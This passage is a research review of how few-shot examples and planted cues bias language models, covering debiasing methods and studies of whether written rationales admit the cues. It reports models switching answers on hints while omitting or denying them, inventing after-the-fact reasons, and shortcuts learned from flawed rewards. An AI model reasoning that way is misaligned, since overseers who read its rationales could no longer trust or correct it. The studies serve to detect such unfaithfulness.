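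They compared random selection with three other methods. The first picks the examples closest in meaning to the new input. The second ranks examples by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. The third uses a determinantal point process (DPP), a statistical model that accounts for two properties of the examples at once. Most of the models tested were OPT, GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Llama 2, all several years old.

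The clearest example is OPT-6.7B, the model whose MaxTG and MaxFG varied most with random selection. The table shows how often it recognised each emotion.

| True emotion | Women, no examples | Men, no examples | Women, with examples | Men, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 55% | 87% | 66% | 57% |
| fear | 92% | 75% | 92% | 92% |
| joy | 83% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| sadness | 52% | 68% | 88% | 42% |

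If the four emotions are equally common, the examples raised overall accuracy from about 72% to 80%. All of the gain was in sentences about women, where accuracy rose from about 71% to 87%, while for men it fell from 74% to 73%. The model also began labeling men's sadness as fear, in 54% of cases compared with 8% for women. Because overall accuracy averages across groups, a method for selecting examples can raise it while widening the gap between groups.

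Guo and colleagues conclude that examples can amplify a model's bias. But in this table, the examples also removed the gaps for fear and joy and shrank the one for anger, and the average gap across the four emotions fell from about 21 points to 14. MaxTG rose from 0.32 to 0.46 because it records only the largest gap. The general claim is also based largely on the most biased run for each model, which is the right figure for judging the worst case but is sensitive to chance.

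A gain in accuracy does not reliably indicate whether bias has fallen or risen. Better selection sometimes reduced both errors and bias. For GPT-J-6B on the emotion task, DPP selection raised accuracy from 84% to 93% compared with random selection, and average MaxFG fell from 0.17 to 0.10. For Ministral-8B, the newest model in the study, similarity selection raised accuracy in detecting toxic comments from 83% to 86% and lowered average MaxTG from 0.11 to 0.04, but the highest MaxFG in any run rose from 0.22 to 0.56.

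This does not show that the models learned the gender differences from the examples. Putting equal numbers of men and women in OPT-6.7B's prompt left the average bias almost unchanged, which suggests that unequal numbers were not the main cause.

### What ReBE achieved

To reduce the bias, Guo and colleagues developed ReBE, short for "Remind with Bias-aware Embedding". It uses prompt tuning, which puts a few artificial tokens at the start of the prompt and trains the numbers that represent them. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

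L = α · L_acc + (1 − α) · L_bias

L_acc is the usual penalty for wrong answers. L_bias is a contrastive loss, which moves the model's internal representations of some examples together and others apart:

L_bias = average over i and j of −log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ]

Here zᵢ is the representation of example i, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes nearby representations from distant ones. Each example j has the same emotion as i but a different group, and each example k has a different emotion but the same group. "He feels sad" should therefore end up close to "She feels sad" and far from "He feels happy".

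With random examples, ReBE lowered OPT-6.7B's highest MaxTG from 0.468 to 0.322 and its highest MaxFG from 0.465 to 0.447, but accuracy fell by about 3 points. With DPP selection, accuracy stayed at 87% and both maxima fell from 0.273 to about 0.25. Most of the other combinations of model and selection method also improved. Guo and colleagues ran these trials on the two models with the highest AvgGF for each selection method, leaving out the largest models, so some of the improvement could be regression to the mean.

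It is also unclear how much the contrastive loss contributes. Training GPT-J-6B with L_bias alone produced very low measured bias but only 26% accuracy, which is about what guessing among four emotions would achieve, and a model that guesses treats everyone alike. L_acc alone gave higher accuracy than the full method (86% against 84%) and lower average bias (MaxFG of 0.14 against 0.18). The full method did better on the highest MaxTG (0.221 against 0.292), so the evidence that L_bias helps comes mainly from extreme cases.

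### When a model ignores its examples

With a pretrained language model, researchers can rarely trace a preference to the training data. They can if they train a small transformer themselves. Harutyunyan and colleagues did this for images of birds, in a dataset called Waterbirds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most training images of waterbirds have water in the background and most of landbirds have land. A separate, frozen network turned each image into a list of 768 numbers, and a transformer with 80 million parameters learned from sequences of the form

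(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, xₙ₊₁)

in which it had to predict the label of the last image from up to 512 labelled examples. In 10% of the examples of each class, the background was the unusual one. Harutyunyan and colleagues then tested the model on images in which background and label were unrelated. They reported accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

The model did about as well with two examples as with 512, so it was not using them. Every training sequence had used the same rule to label birds, so the model could store the rule in its weights and apply it without using the context. Researchers call this in-weights learning. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why in-context learning can emerge and then disappear as training continues.

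Harutyunyan and colleagues solved this problem by shuffling the 768 numbers differently for each sequence. The stored rule no longer worked, so the model had to infer the current one from the examples. A gap of about 5 points remained between the common and the worst combinations of bird and background.

Another flaw in the training sequences was that background predicted the label both in the examples and in the image to be classified, so the model could do well by relying on it. The remedy was to insert an extra test image after every example, chosen so that all four combinations of background and label were equally likely, and to train only on the answers to these images. A restriction on the model's attention kept the extra images from affecting anything else in the sequence. Guessing from the background now led to errors in training, as it would on an anti-cue test set.

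The remedy made little difference on the original images once the researchers shuffled the numbers, because the frozen network represented birds much more clearly than backgrounds. It led to a large improvement when they added a strong background signal to the image data and trained new models on it.

However, a good score did not mean that the model could recognise a misleading feature from the examples. When tested on the version with the strong signal, the model trained on the original images classified all the common combinations correctly and all the unusual ones incorrectly. When it had to classify backgrounds, with the type of bird as the misleading feature, its worst-case accuracy was 9.3%. Yet it scored 99.7% on a new task, telling one bird species from another with no misleading feature present. It had apparently learned to ignore one kind of background.

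Training on many tasks helped. Harutyunyan and colleagues made artificial tasks from photographs of 191 species and other categories by copying some features of one class into a minority of the other class's images. The resulting model worked on categories it had never seen and outperformed standard methods on Waterbirds. Performance held up until the added signal reached about 40% of the average size of the image data, but the model still failed completely when the background signal was at full strength.

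### A hidden cause of both input and answer

In these bird experiments, the researchers knew the misleading feature and could label it. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, study an unrecorded confounder. In one of their examples, a review calls a restaurant's service "a little slow", which might be a compliment in Italy and a complaint in Britain. Location affects both what people write and how they rate a restaurant, but the data may not include it.

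Their mathematical setting is linear regression, where the answer is a number:

y = w*ᵀx + ε

xⱼ = rⱼε + κⱼ

The vector w* contains the true effect of each feature on y, and κⱼ is independent noise. Earlier theory assumed that ε, the part of y that the features do not explain, was unrelated to x, but here ε influences both x and y. The number rⱼ is the confounding strength of feature j, which Wang and colleagues also define as E[xⱼε]. The two definitions agree if ε has variance 1.

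An ordinary regression line shows how the bias arises. Suppose there is one feature, x, with a true slope of 2, and ε and κ both have variance 1. The fitted slope will be 2 + r/(1 + r²), which is 2.4 when r = 0.5, because it includes part of the effect of ε. The line still predicts y well as long as the confounding stays the same, just as a cue works well on ordinary reviews. It is misleading when x changes independently of ε, or when someone wants to know the effect of x itself.

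A transformer does not fit a line directly, so Wang and colleagues had to derive its bias differently. They built on earlier results showing that a simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent, a method that gradually reduces error, on the examples in its prompt. They compared the weights that would give unbiased predictions with those that training on confounded data produces. If w_u and w_b are the slopes that the two sets of weights imply, their main bound is

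w_u[j] − w_b[j] ≥ rⱼ · O( (Σₗ rₗ) · (Σᵥ w*[v]) · σ² ) + a remainder

where σ² is the variance of ε and O(·) hides constants. The error in the prediction is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the value of its feature.

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a bias proportional to the confounding strength. That is accurate for one rⱼ if the sum of all the strengths is fixed. If every strength doubles, the leading term quadruples, and if positive and negative strengths cancel, it vanishes. Ordinary regression has no such cancellation. In experiments with a five-layer transformer, the total prediction error rose with the strength, as expected, but not proportionally. It went from 0.28 to 0.60 as the strength increased fourfold.

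### The two steps of DDbias

The correction, Double-Debiasing (DDbias), does not change the model's weights. It requires a small set of examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) without the hidden confounder, such as data from a website that shows a few visitors random recommendations.

1. Prompt the model with these examples and their original labels, and record its biased predictions ŷᵢ.
2. Replace each label with the residual yᵢ − ŷᵢ and prompt the model again, so that it predicts its own error on the new input. Add this to the original prediction.

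In the second step, the model implicitly looks for the slope w that minimises

L(w) = (1/2n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)²

If θ̂ is that slope, the corrected prediction for a new input x is ŷ + θ̂ᵀx. Suppose the model still predicts with a slope of 2.4 when the true slope is 2. For a clean example with x = 10 and y = 20, it predicts 24, so the residual is −4, and the residuals have a slope of −0.4. For a new input of 5, the model predicts 12, and the correction of −2 brings this to the true value of 10.

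Wang and colleagues argue that a biased model's own predictions can be used to correct it, because the bias in the weights only shifts the starting point of the implicit gradient descent, and the squared error has a single minimum. This requires enough steps to reach that minimum, which is a demanding assumption for a network with few layers.

The clean examples do not have to be perfect. If a share ρ of the n examples is confounded with average strength r̄, the remaining bias is at most

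C · ( 1/(λ√((1 − ρ)n)) + ρr̄ )

where C is a constant and λ measures how much the clean inputs vary in their least varied direction. Adding examples shrinks the first term but not the second, so a large, slightly contaminated set still leaves some bias. In the five-layer experiments, DDbias reduced the error by more than half at every confounding strength, for example from 0.60 to 0.26 at the highest.

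Transformers can also handle confounded data that include an instrumental variable, which affects the input and is related to the answer only through the input. Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2025), in *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, prove that transformers can then imitate two-stage least squares, a standard correction in economics. DDbias requires the clean examples instead of an instrument.

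### From small transformers to language models

Researchers can change a small transformer's training data to see how training affects in-context learning and to test an explanation. The effects are unlikely to be the same size in language models. The bird classifier's first experiments used only bird images, whereas a language model learns from text about many tasks. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested mainly one model size and caution that larger models might behave differently.

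The bird classifier does suggest a possible reason why Text-Davinci-002 kept judging reviews by sentiment when half of its examples contradicted that rule. Sentiment classification is so familiar that the model may have recognised the task and largely ignored the labels. Si and colleagues discuss a similar explanation, that in-context learning works partly by recognising known tasks, but their experiment does not test it. The model does not ignore all examples, since it readily switched from sentiment to topic when the examples required it.

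The theory behind DDbias is further from ordinary prompting. It covers a single simplified attention layer, and the confounding is in the training data, so adding more examples with the same confounding would not remove the bias. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on confounded restaurant data from Yelp. With 60 clean examples, the average error in predicting a restaurant's popularity fell from 23.8 to 16.7 on a scale of about 100. With 15 examples, it fell only to 22.8, a larger error than that of two existing causal methods. The inputs were ten sentiment scores for each restaurant instead of the reviews, so the result is weak evidence about text prompts.

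## Whether the written rationale reveals the cue

The experiments described so far detect a cue by comparing a model's answers to many prompts. A user usually has only one prompt, one answer and perhaps a rationale, and would have to learn from the rationale that a cue such as "Tuesday" changed the answer. To test whether this is possible, researchers plant a cue, check that it changes the answer, and read the rationale to see whether it mentions the cue.

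Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They took multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and reordered the options in the few-shot examples so that the correct one was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions. The models' rationales never mentioned the reordering, according to a summary in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). When the pattern led them to a wrong option, they still wrote detailed arguments for it.

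Both models are long obsolete, and many newer ones write different kinds of rationales. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write at length before they answer. These models compare alternatives, express doubt and recheck earlier steps, so there are more places in the text where a cue could appear.

### A two-step test

In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven conventional ones on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. All ten models wrote a rationale before answering. The test has two steps:

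1. Ask a question without the cue, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different option. Keep the question only if the model switches to that option.
2. Give the second rationale to a judge, here GPT-4o, which decides whether the model credits the cue with changing its answer.

The articulation rate is the share of switched answers that pass the second step. The judge had to quote its evidence and follow strict rules. A rationale did not pass if it only repeated the cue, or if it said that the cue pointed to B but the model would have chosen B anyway.

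Three of the seven cues were in few-shot examples. In the first, easy questions had a black square next to each correct option, and the final question had a square next to an option that could be wrong. The second used white squares, because the black-square test dates from 2024 and the models might have seen it in training. In the third, one example gave a wrong answer to a question, and the prompt then repeated that question after warning that some labels might be wrong.

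| Model | Black square | White square | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 35% | 32% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 22% | 25% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Qwen) | 17% | 14% | 14% |
| highest conventional model | 4% | 3% | 2% |

The reasoning models credited the cues far more often than the conventional models did. Even so, about two thirds of Gemini's rationales for answers that had switched did not mention the black square. (Chua and Evans name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the conventional model that credited the black square most often, at 3%, but their detailed results put Grok-2 at 3.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.)

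The rationales that passed were not equally informative. In one, Gemini wrote that its calculation supported (A) but that it had to select the marked option, which clearly warns the reader. On another question, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the square, took it to mark the supposed correct answer, and continued, "I need to figure out why." It then looked for arguments for that answer.

Some answers switch by chance. When Chua and Evans added only the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:", between 1.1% and 4.2% of answers changed, depending on the model. The black square changed between 13% and 44%, so it clearly had an effect. But when an answer changes by chance, the cue did not influence it and the rationale has no reason to mention the cue, so including these cases lowers the articulation rate. This could affect Qwen's reasoning model the most, since 4.0% of its answers changed by chance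 and 15.8% changed with the square. If chance explained a quarter of its switches, its true articulation rate would be about 23% instead of 17%. The real correction is probably smaller, because a random change often lands on an option without the square.

### What the rate leaves out

An articulation rate covers only the answers that switched, so it does not show how many did. For someone who relies on rationales, it matters more how often the black square changed the answer without the model crediting it. That figure is the switch rate multiplied by one minus the articulation rate. All the figures in the next table are shares of the questions on which the square marked a different answer from the model's original one.

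| Model | Switched | Switched and credited the square | Switched silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 15.8% | 2.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, conventional | 13.9% | 0.1% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.6% | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, conventional | 15.1% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, conventional | 20.4% | 0.2% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conventional | 43.5% | 1.3% | 42.2% |

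The articulation rate of Qwen's reasoning model was nearly 30 times that of the conventional one, but the two switched answers without mentioning the cue almost equally often. The same was roughly true of the Gemini models. DeepSeek-R1 made these silent switches much less often than DeepSeek-V3, but about 70% of the improvement came from switching less often overall.

The rate also leaves out false confessions, in which a model attributes its answer to a cue that did not change it. Chua and Evans measured these separately. When the reasoning models attributed their answers to the black square, it had changed the answer in 68% to 88% of cases. For Gemini, random attribution would have given about 16%, so its attributions were more accurate than chance.

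Statements crediting the cue were less informative for another cue, a sentence in the question saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Gemini credited the professor in 68% of the answers that switched, the highest rate in the study for any model and cue. But only 24% of its statements crediting the professor came with a switched answer. In the rest, it would have given the same answer without the professor. Those statements may still be true, because a model can rely on an expert's opinion even when it could have reached the same answer alone. A test based on switched answers cannot show whether the model relied on that opinion.

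### Why reasoning models credit cues more often

Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from training. Developers usually train conventional chat models with a reward model, which scores whole responses, including the rationale, by how much people are likely to prefer them. The reward model scores each response without information about how the answer would have changed without the cue. It may therefore give a lower score to a response that honestly mentions the cue, because the mention looks like confusion. DeepSeek-R1's main training rewarded only correct final answers, so saying that a cue influenced the answer was not penalized. Saying so may even have helped, if writing down every consideration makes it easier for the model to weigh them.

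The researchers tested the first part of this explanation by sampling each reasoning model ten times on the same question and looking for two responses with the same answer, one crediting the cue and one not. GPT-4o then acted as a reward model and scored each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. The response that left out the cue won in 63% of comparisons for Gemini and 71% for Qwen. The results for individual cues are higher, from 65% to 100%, so the two sets of figures may treat ties differently. Shorter responses also tended to leave out the cue, so a penalty on length would favour omitting it too.

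This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o is not the reward model that any of these developers used, and nobody retrained a model with and without a reward model to compare the results. The wrong-label prompt included an instruction not to be biased by the examples, so GPT-4o may have preferred responses that did not mention the cue because a response crediting the wrong label had disobeyed that instruction. The black-square prompt had no such instruction, and GPT-4o still preferred the responses that did not mention the cue. This comparison could not be made for DeepSeek-R1, whose ten samples never included both kinds of response to a black-square question.

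The evidence is mixed on whether models can learn to credit cues through imitation alone. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama-70B to imitate 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's rationales and answers, without reinforcement learning. This model credited the professor 48% of the time, compared with 8% for the ordinary Llama model, so imitation can evidently pass on part of the habit, but it credited the black square only 9% of the time. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested models that read images as well as text, and found that reasoning models trained only by imitation almost never credited the cue, no better than conventional models. Only reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did so at a substantial rate.

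### Obvious and subtle cues

A black square next to an option is hard to miss. The pattern that Turpin and colleagues used is subtler, because it exists only across the examples and leaves no mark on the question itself. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared three levels of cue in few-shot examples for text-only models:

- Easy: cultural references or framing that nudge the model towards an answer.
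- Medium: a visible mark on the correct option.
- Difficult: the correct option always comes first, as in the 2023 experiment.

They built the medium and difficult tests from pairs of questions that differed only in whether the cue pointed to the right or the wrong answer. They analyzed a cue only if switching it between the right and wrong answers made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. GPT-4.1 then sorted the rationales by whether the tested model relied on the cue, mentioned it but discarded it, or did not mention it.

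The reasoning models credited easy and medium cues somewhat more often than the conventional models did, but both rarely credited the difficult cue. So the improvement since 2023 is mainly for cues visible in the prompt, and the original result largely holds for the difficult cue, on which it was based.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to mention. A marked option looks like information about the answer, whereas the position of the correct option looks irrelevant. Their tests on photographs fit this idea. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading feature, every model acknowledged relying on the background at a substantial rate. On a set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is more common among women, no model acknowledged using gender to judge hair colour, although many mentioned gender in their rationales. The researchers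 say they have no theory of why some cues are easier to articulate.

If the idea is right, the rationale is least likely to mention the cues that a user would most want to know about, which are those that aren't sensible reasons for the answer.

A model that scores well above chance on the nonsense questions in *ABCD* must be relying on a pattern in the prompt. GPT-OSS referred directly to the answers in the examples when it reasoned about a new question. Qwen3-8B consistently scored above 50% but did not discuss them. GPT-OSS may have referred to the answers because a nonsense question offers nothing else to reason about, whereas an ordinary exam question gives a model plenty of other material for a rationale. In a review of earlier work, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that rationales tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well.

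A rationale can also reveal a cue without mentioning it. Balasubramanian and colleagues found many "inconsistent" rationales, in which the model reasons correctly towards the right answer and then abruptly gives the wrong one. These were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a sudden reversal may be a warning even if the model never explains it. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) describes the same behaviour in newer models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. When shown a screenshot of repeated elements with one altered, the models sometimes described the alteration, began to work out the correct value, and then changed it to match the other elements. That experiment used images and no few-shot examples, but a repeated pattern similarly overrode the evidence.

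### Results that depend on the judge

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young added hints that pointed to a wrong option, and the models switched to that option in 10,276 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate at which rationales acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters used per token explained only about 7% of the variation.

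These rates are much higher than those for the black square, but the hints were sentences or labels in the question and did not involve few-shot examples. One was a claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young also tried moving the wrong option to position (A), which loosely resembles the 2023 cue. This changed only 186 answers, and he left it out of the comparison.

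Results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the method matters. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that it acknowledged similar hints 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time. Young later obtained 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Young (2026) examined the last of these in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, which applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 rationales. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search and passed any rationale without a match to a panel of three language models. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Their overall rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The phrase search's results by type of hint imply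 an overall rate of about 82%, so the 74.4% figure is uncertain. The next table compares the other two classifiers.

| Hint | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| a professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| the model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| an answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| the answer that an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
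| an answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

When the judges disagreed over the professor, only the search and panel counted the rationale as faithful in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that they often did not present the professor's opinion as a reason. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models according to the search and panel but seventh according to Claude, so the choice of judge also changes which model looks best.

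Young does not claim that any of the classifiers is correct, and there is no way to tell without labels from human readers. Chua and Evans checked some of their judge's decisions by hand. They also found that changing the judge's instructions shifted the articulation rates of all models similarly, so their comparison between models is more trustworthy than the rates. Young's rankings show that comparisons between models are not this stable in every study.

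Some rationales mention a cue but deny its influence. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes a model that had learned by imitation to sound independent. The model wrote that it should not let popular opinion influence its judgement, gave no analysis of the question and then answered incorrectly. A search for key phrases would count this as a mention, and a careless reader might find it reassuring. Other rationales show no sign of the cue. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a misleading hint changes the model's answer but barely changes the rationale.

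The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text the judge reads. Reasoning models typically write a long private rationale and then a response for the user. Young searched both for words associated with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the private rationales but only 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing simply because a short response leaves out most of the rationale. The study does not compare the hint with other omitted details. A user who sees only the response usually won't learn about the hint.

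Commercial models often don't reveal their full reasoning. Balasubramanian and colleagues had only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and *Pattern over Pixels* left two OpenAI models out of its analysis because their reasoning was encrypted. Nobody appears to have published articulation rates for the leading commercial models of late 2026.

Most of these studies use cues that point to a wrong answer, so they may overstate how often models acknowledge cues. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged a cue more often when it conflicted with the right answer than when it agreed. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, an accidental cue will often agree with the right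 answer, so the model may use it many times without saying so before it causes the first error.

### Contradictions without a planted cue

An articulation test requires a known cue. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful rationales without one. They asked questions in pairs, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. They first removed any pair where the same answer could be right for both questions. The prompts contained no examples or hints, so any bias had to be the instinctive kind.

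In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly about the hemispheres and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered "no". Either rationale might convince someone who read only that one. Across 200 attempts at each question, the model answered "no" 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

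The researchers collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs from 15 models and a pretrained baseline. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same type, its answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it answered less accurately was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

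GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. The conditions are strict, so these rates exclude weaker biases. When the researchers collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

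More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly with a much larger reasoning budget. The model invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no" on some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

A contradiction shows that something is wrong with at least one rationale, but not what caused it. Arcuschin and colleagues note that a different wording might lead the model to recall different facts, which would then really determine the answer. They favour the explanation that the model leans towards an answer first and finds reasons afterwards, though they call the evidence preliminary. Models often gave different facts about the same thing, such as two release dates for one film, in a way that supported the same answer to both questions. The researchers could also partly detect the leaning in a model's internal activity before it wrote any of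 the rationale.

### Confidence that rises too early

If a cue settles the answer before the reasoning begins, the model should be confident of that answer from the first few steps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, turned this into a detection method called ConfLens. It divides the rationale into steps and, after each one, makes the model answer at once. It then examines the probabilities pᵢ that the model assigns to every possible next token:

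C = Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

C is the negative entropy of the distribution, and it is close to zero when the model is committed to one answer. For two tokens, C is −0.69 when each has a probability of 0.5 and −0.06 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The method plots C over the course of the rationale and measures the area under the curve. A high value means that the model committed early. The calculation does not require the correct answer or knowledge of the cue.

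Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and code in three settings. In the first, the prompt included the correct answer as a hint and attributed it to a Stanford professor. In the second, they trained the model on data that contained hints to the answer, such as a question number that matched the solution. In these two settings, they counted a rationale as a shortcut if the answer was right with the hint and wrong without it. In the third, the training rewarded certain wrong answers, such as any number divisible by 5, and they counted a rationale as a shortcut if the answer satisfied only this flawed reward.

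The table shows F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B. F1 combines the share of shortcuts a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The baseline is GPT-4o, which read the rationales and looked for mistakes, faulty logic or signs of deception.

| Setting | GPT-4o reading the rationale | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|
| mathematics, professor's hint | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| mathematics, answer in the training data | 0.62 | 0.90 |
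| mathematics, flawed reward | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| code, professor's hint | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| code, answer in the training data | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| code, flawed reward | 0.52 | 0.80 |

For comparison, a method that flagged every rationale would score 0.67 if half of them were shortcuts. ConfLens did well where training had taught the model to take a shortcut, but much less well where the cue was only in the prompt, which is closer to a misleading few-shot example. The researchers did not test few-shot cues.

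A model can also be confident early without having used a shortcut. It may be confident of an easy answer, such as the capital of France, before it writes any of its rationale, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that models often continue a rationale long after they have settled on an answer. The mathematics test used only difficult problems, so it does not show how many false alarms easy ones would cause. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, and it needs labelled examples of shortcuts to set the alarm threshold.

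## Collecting biased and unbiased rationales by changing labels and examples

A detector such as ConfLens needs some rationales that researchers already know to be shortcuts, and ordinary datasets don't include any. Li and colleagues, whose causal graph appears in the opening section, produce such rationales by changing the labels and demonstrations in a prompt. They use the results to train a small second model that tells biased rationales from unbiased ones. When this model classifies a rationale as biased, the language model runs again with new demonstrations. The method is called supervised rationale verification and feedback (SRVF).

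### Relation bias

Li and colleagues built SRVF for relation extraction. In this task, a model reads a sentence with two marked entities and chooses the relation between them from a fixed list. SemEval, one of their three main datasets, has nine named relations and the option "Other".

In "data is derived from a study", the correct relation between "data" and "study" is Entity-Origin, because the data come from the study. A language model may answer Product-Producer instead, because it associates data with things that someone produces. The producers are the investigators, whom the sentence does not mention. Li and colleagues use the term "relation bias" for when a model picks a relation that fits its associations with the entities and neglects the meaning of the sentence.

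The same two entities can have different relations in different sentences. The relation between eggs and a box is Entity-Destination in "please move the eggs into the box" and Content-Container in "there are 5 eggs in the box". *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (2025) describes a related problem in the datasets, where entity names alone often predict the relation. It introduces DREB, a benchmark that replaces the entities to break this link.

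### Two collections of rationales

SRVF starts with 5 to 50 labelled sentences for each relation. These sentences come without rationales, so the language model writes rationales for them.

Li and colleagues collect the unbiased rationales through what they call label-guided intervention:

1. Give the model the sentence, the two entities and the correct relation, and ask it to explain why that relation holds. They write this as do(Y = correct label).
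2. Give the model the resulting rationale and the sentence, without the label, and ask which relation follows. This is do(R = rationale). Keep the rationale if the model returns the correct label.

For the sentence about the study, a rationale might explain that "derived from" makes the study the source of the data. If the model then answers Entity-Origin, the rationale goes into the unbiased collection.

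Diversified intervention collects biased rationales. The model gets the same study sentence without its label, after a demonstration with a different label, such as a sentence about a car maker labelled Product-Producer. This intervention is written as do(I = demonstration). If the model gives any wrong answer for the study sentence, that answer and its rationale go into the biased collection. Demonstrations with various labels can provoke different errors on one sentence, which makes the collection more varied.

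### Training the supervisor

The second model, the rationale supervisor, is a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. It converts each rationale into a vector, and the similarity of two rationales is the dot product of their vectors. Like ReBE, SRVF uses contrastive training, here with four kinds of pairs.

| Pair of rationales | Effect of training |
|---|---|
| two unbiased ones for the same correct relation | closer |
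| two biased ones with the same correct relation and the same wrong answer | closer |
| a biased and an unbiased one for the same sentence | further apart |
| two biased ones for different kinds of error | further apart |

If S⁺ is the set of pairs that should be close and S⁻ the set that should be far apart, the training minimises

L = −log [ (1/|S⁺|) · Σ_{S⁺} exp(sim(r₁, r₂)/τ) / Σ_{S⁺ ∪ S⁻} exp(sim(r₁, r₂)/τ) ]

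The constant τ has the same role as in ReBE. Li and colleagues set it to 0.2, and values up to 1 worked about equally well. At 0.05, Llama-2-7b-chat with SRVF scored about 35 on average, compared with 44 without correction, so a badly trained supervisor can lower performance.

An ordinary classifier could also separate biased rationales from unbiased ones. SRVF needs to distinguish different errors as well, because it uses the supervisor to choose the new demonstrations.

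### Choosing new examples

Suppose the model answers "Product-Producer" for a new sentence and gives the rationale r. The supervisor compares r only with stored rationales that ended in the same answer. Some are unbiased rationales for sentences whose relation really is Product-Producer, and others are biased rationales for sentences that the model misread. The score is

p_b = (highest similarity of r to a biased rationale) − (highest similarity of r to an unbiased rationale)

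If p_b is above zero, SRVF treats the answer as biased. Here is an invented example:

| Stored rationale that ended in "Product-Producer" | Collection | Similarity to r |
|---|---|---|
| a quotation taken from a report | biased | 0.82 |
| a parcel sent from a warehouse | biased | 0.55 |
| cars and their maker | unbiased | 0.57 |
| honey and bees | unbiased | 0.40 |

The score is 0.82 − 0.57 = 0.25, so SRVF rejects the answer. The score depends only on the closest rationale in each collection, so one mislabeled sentence in the dataset can decide the outcome.

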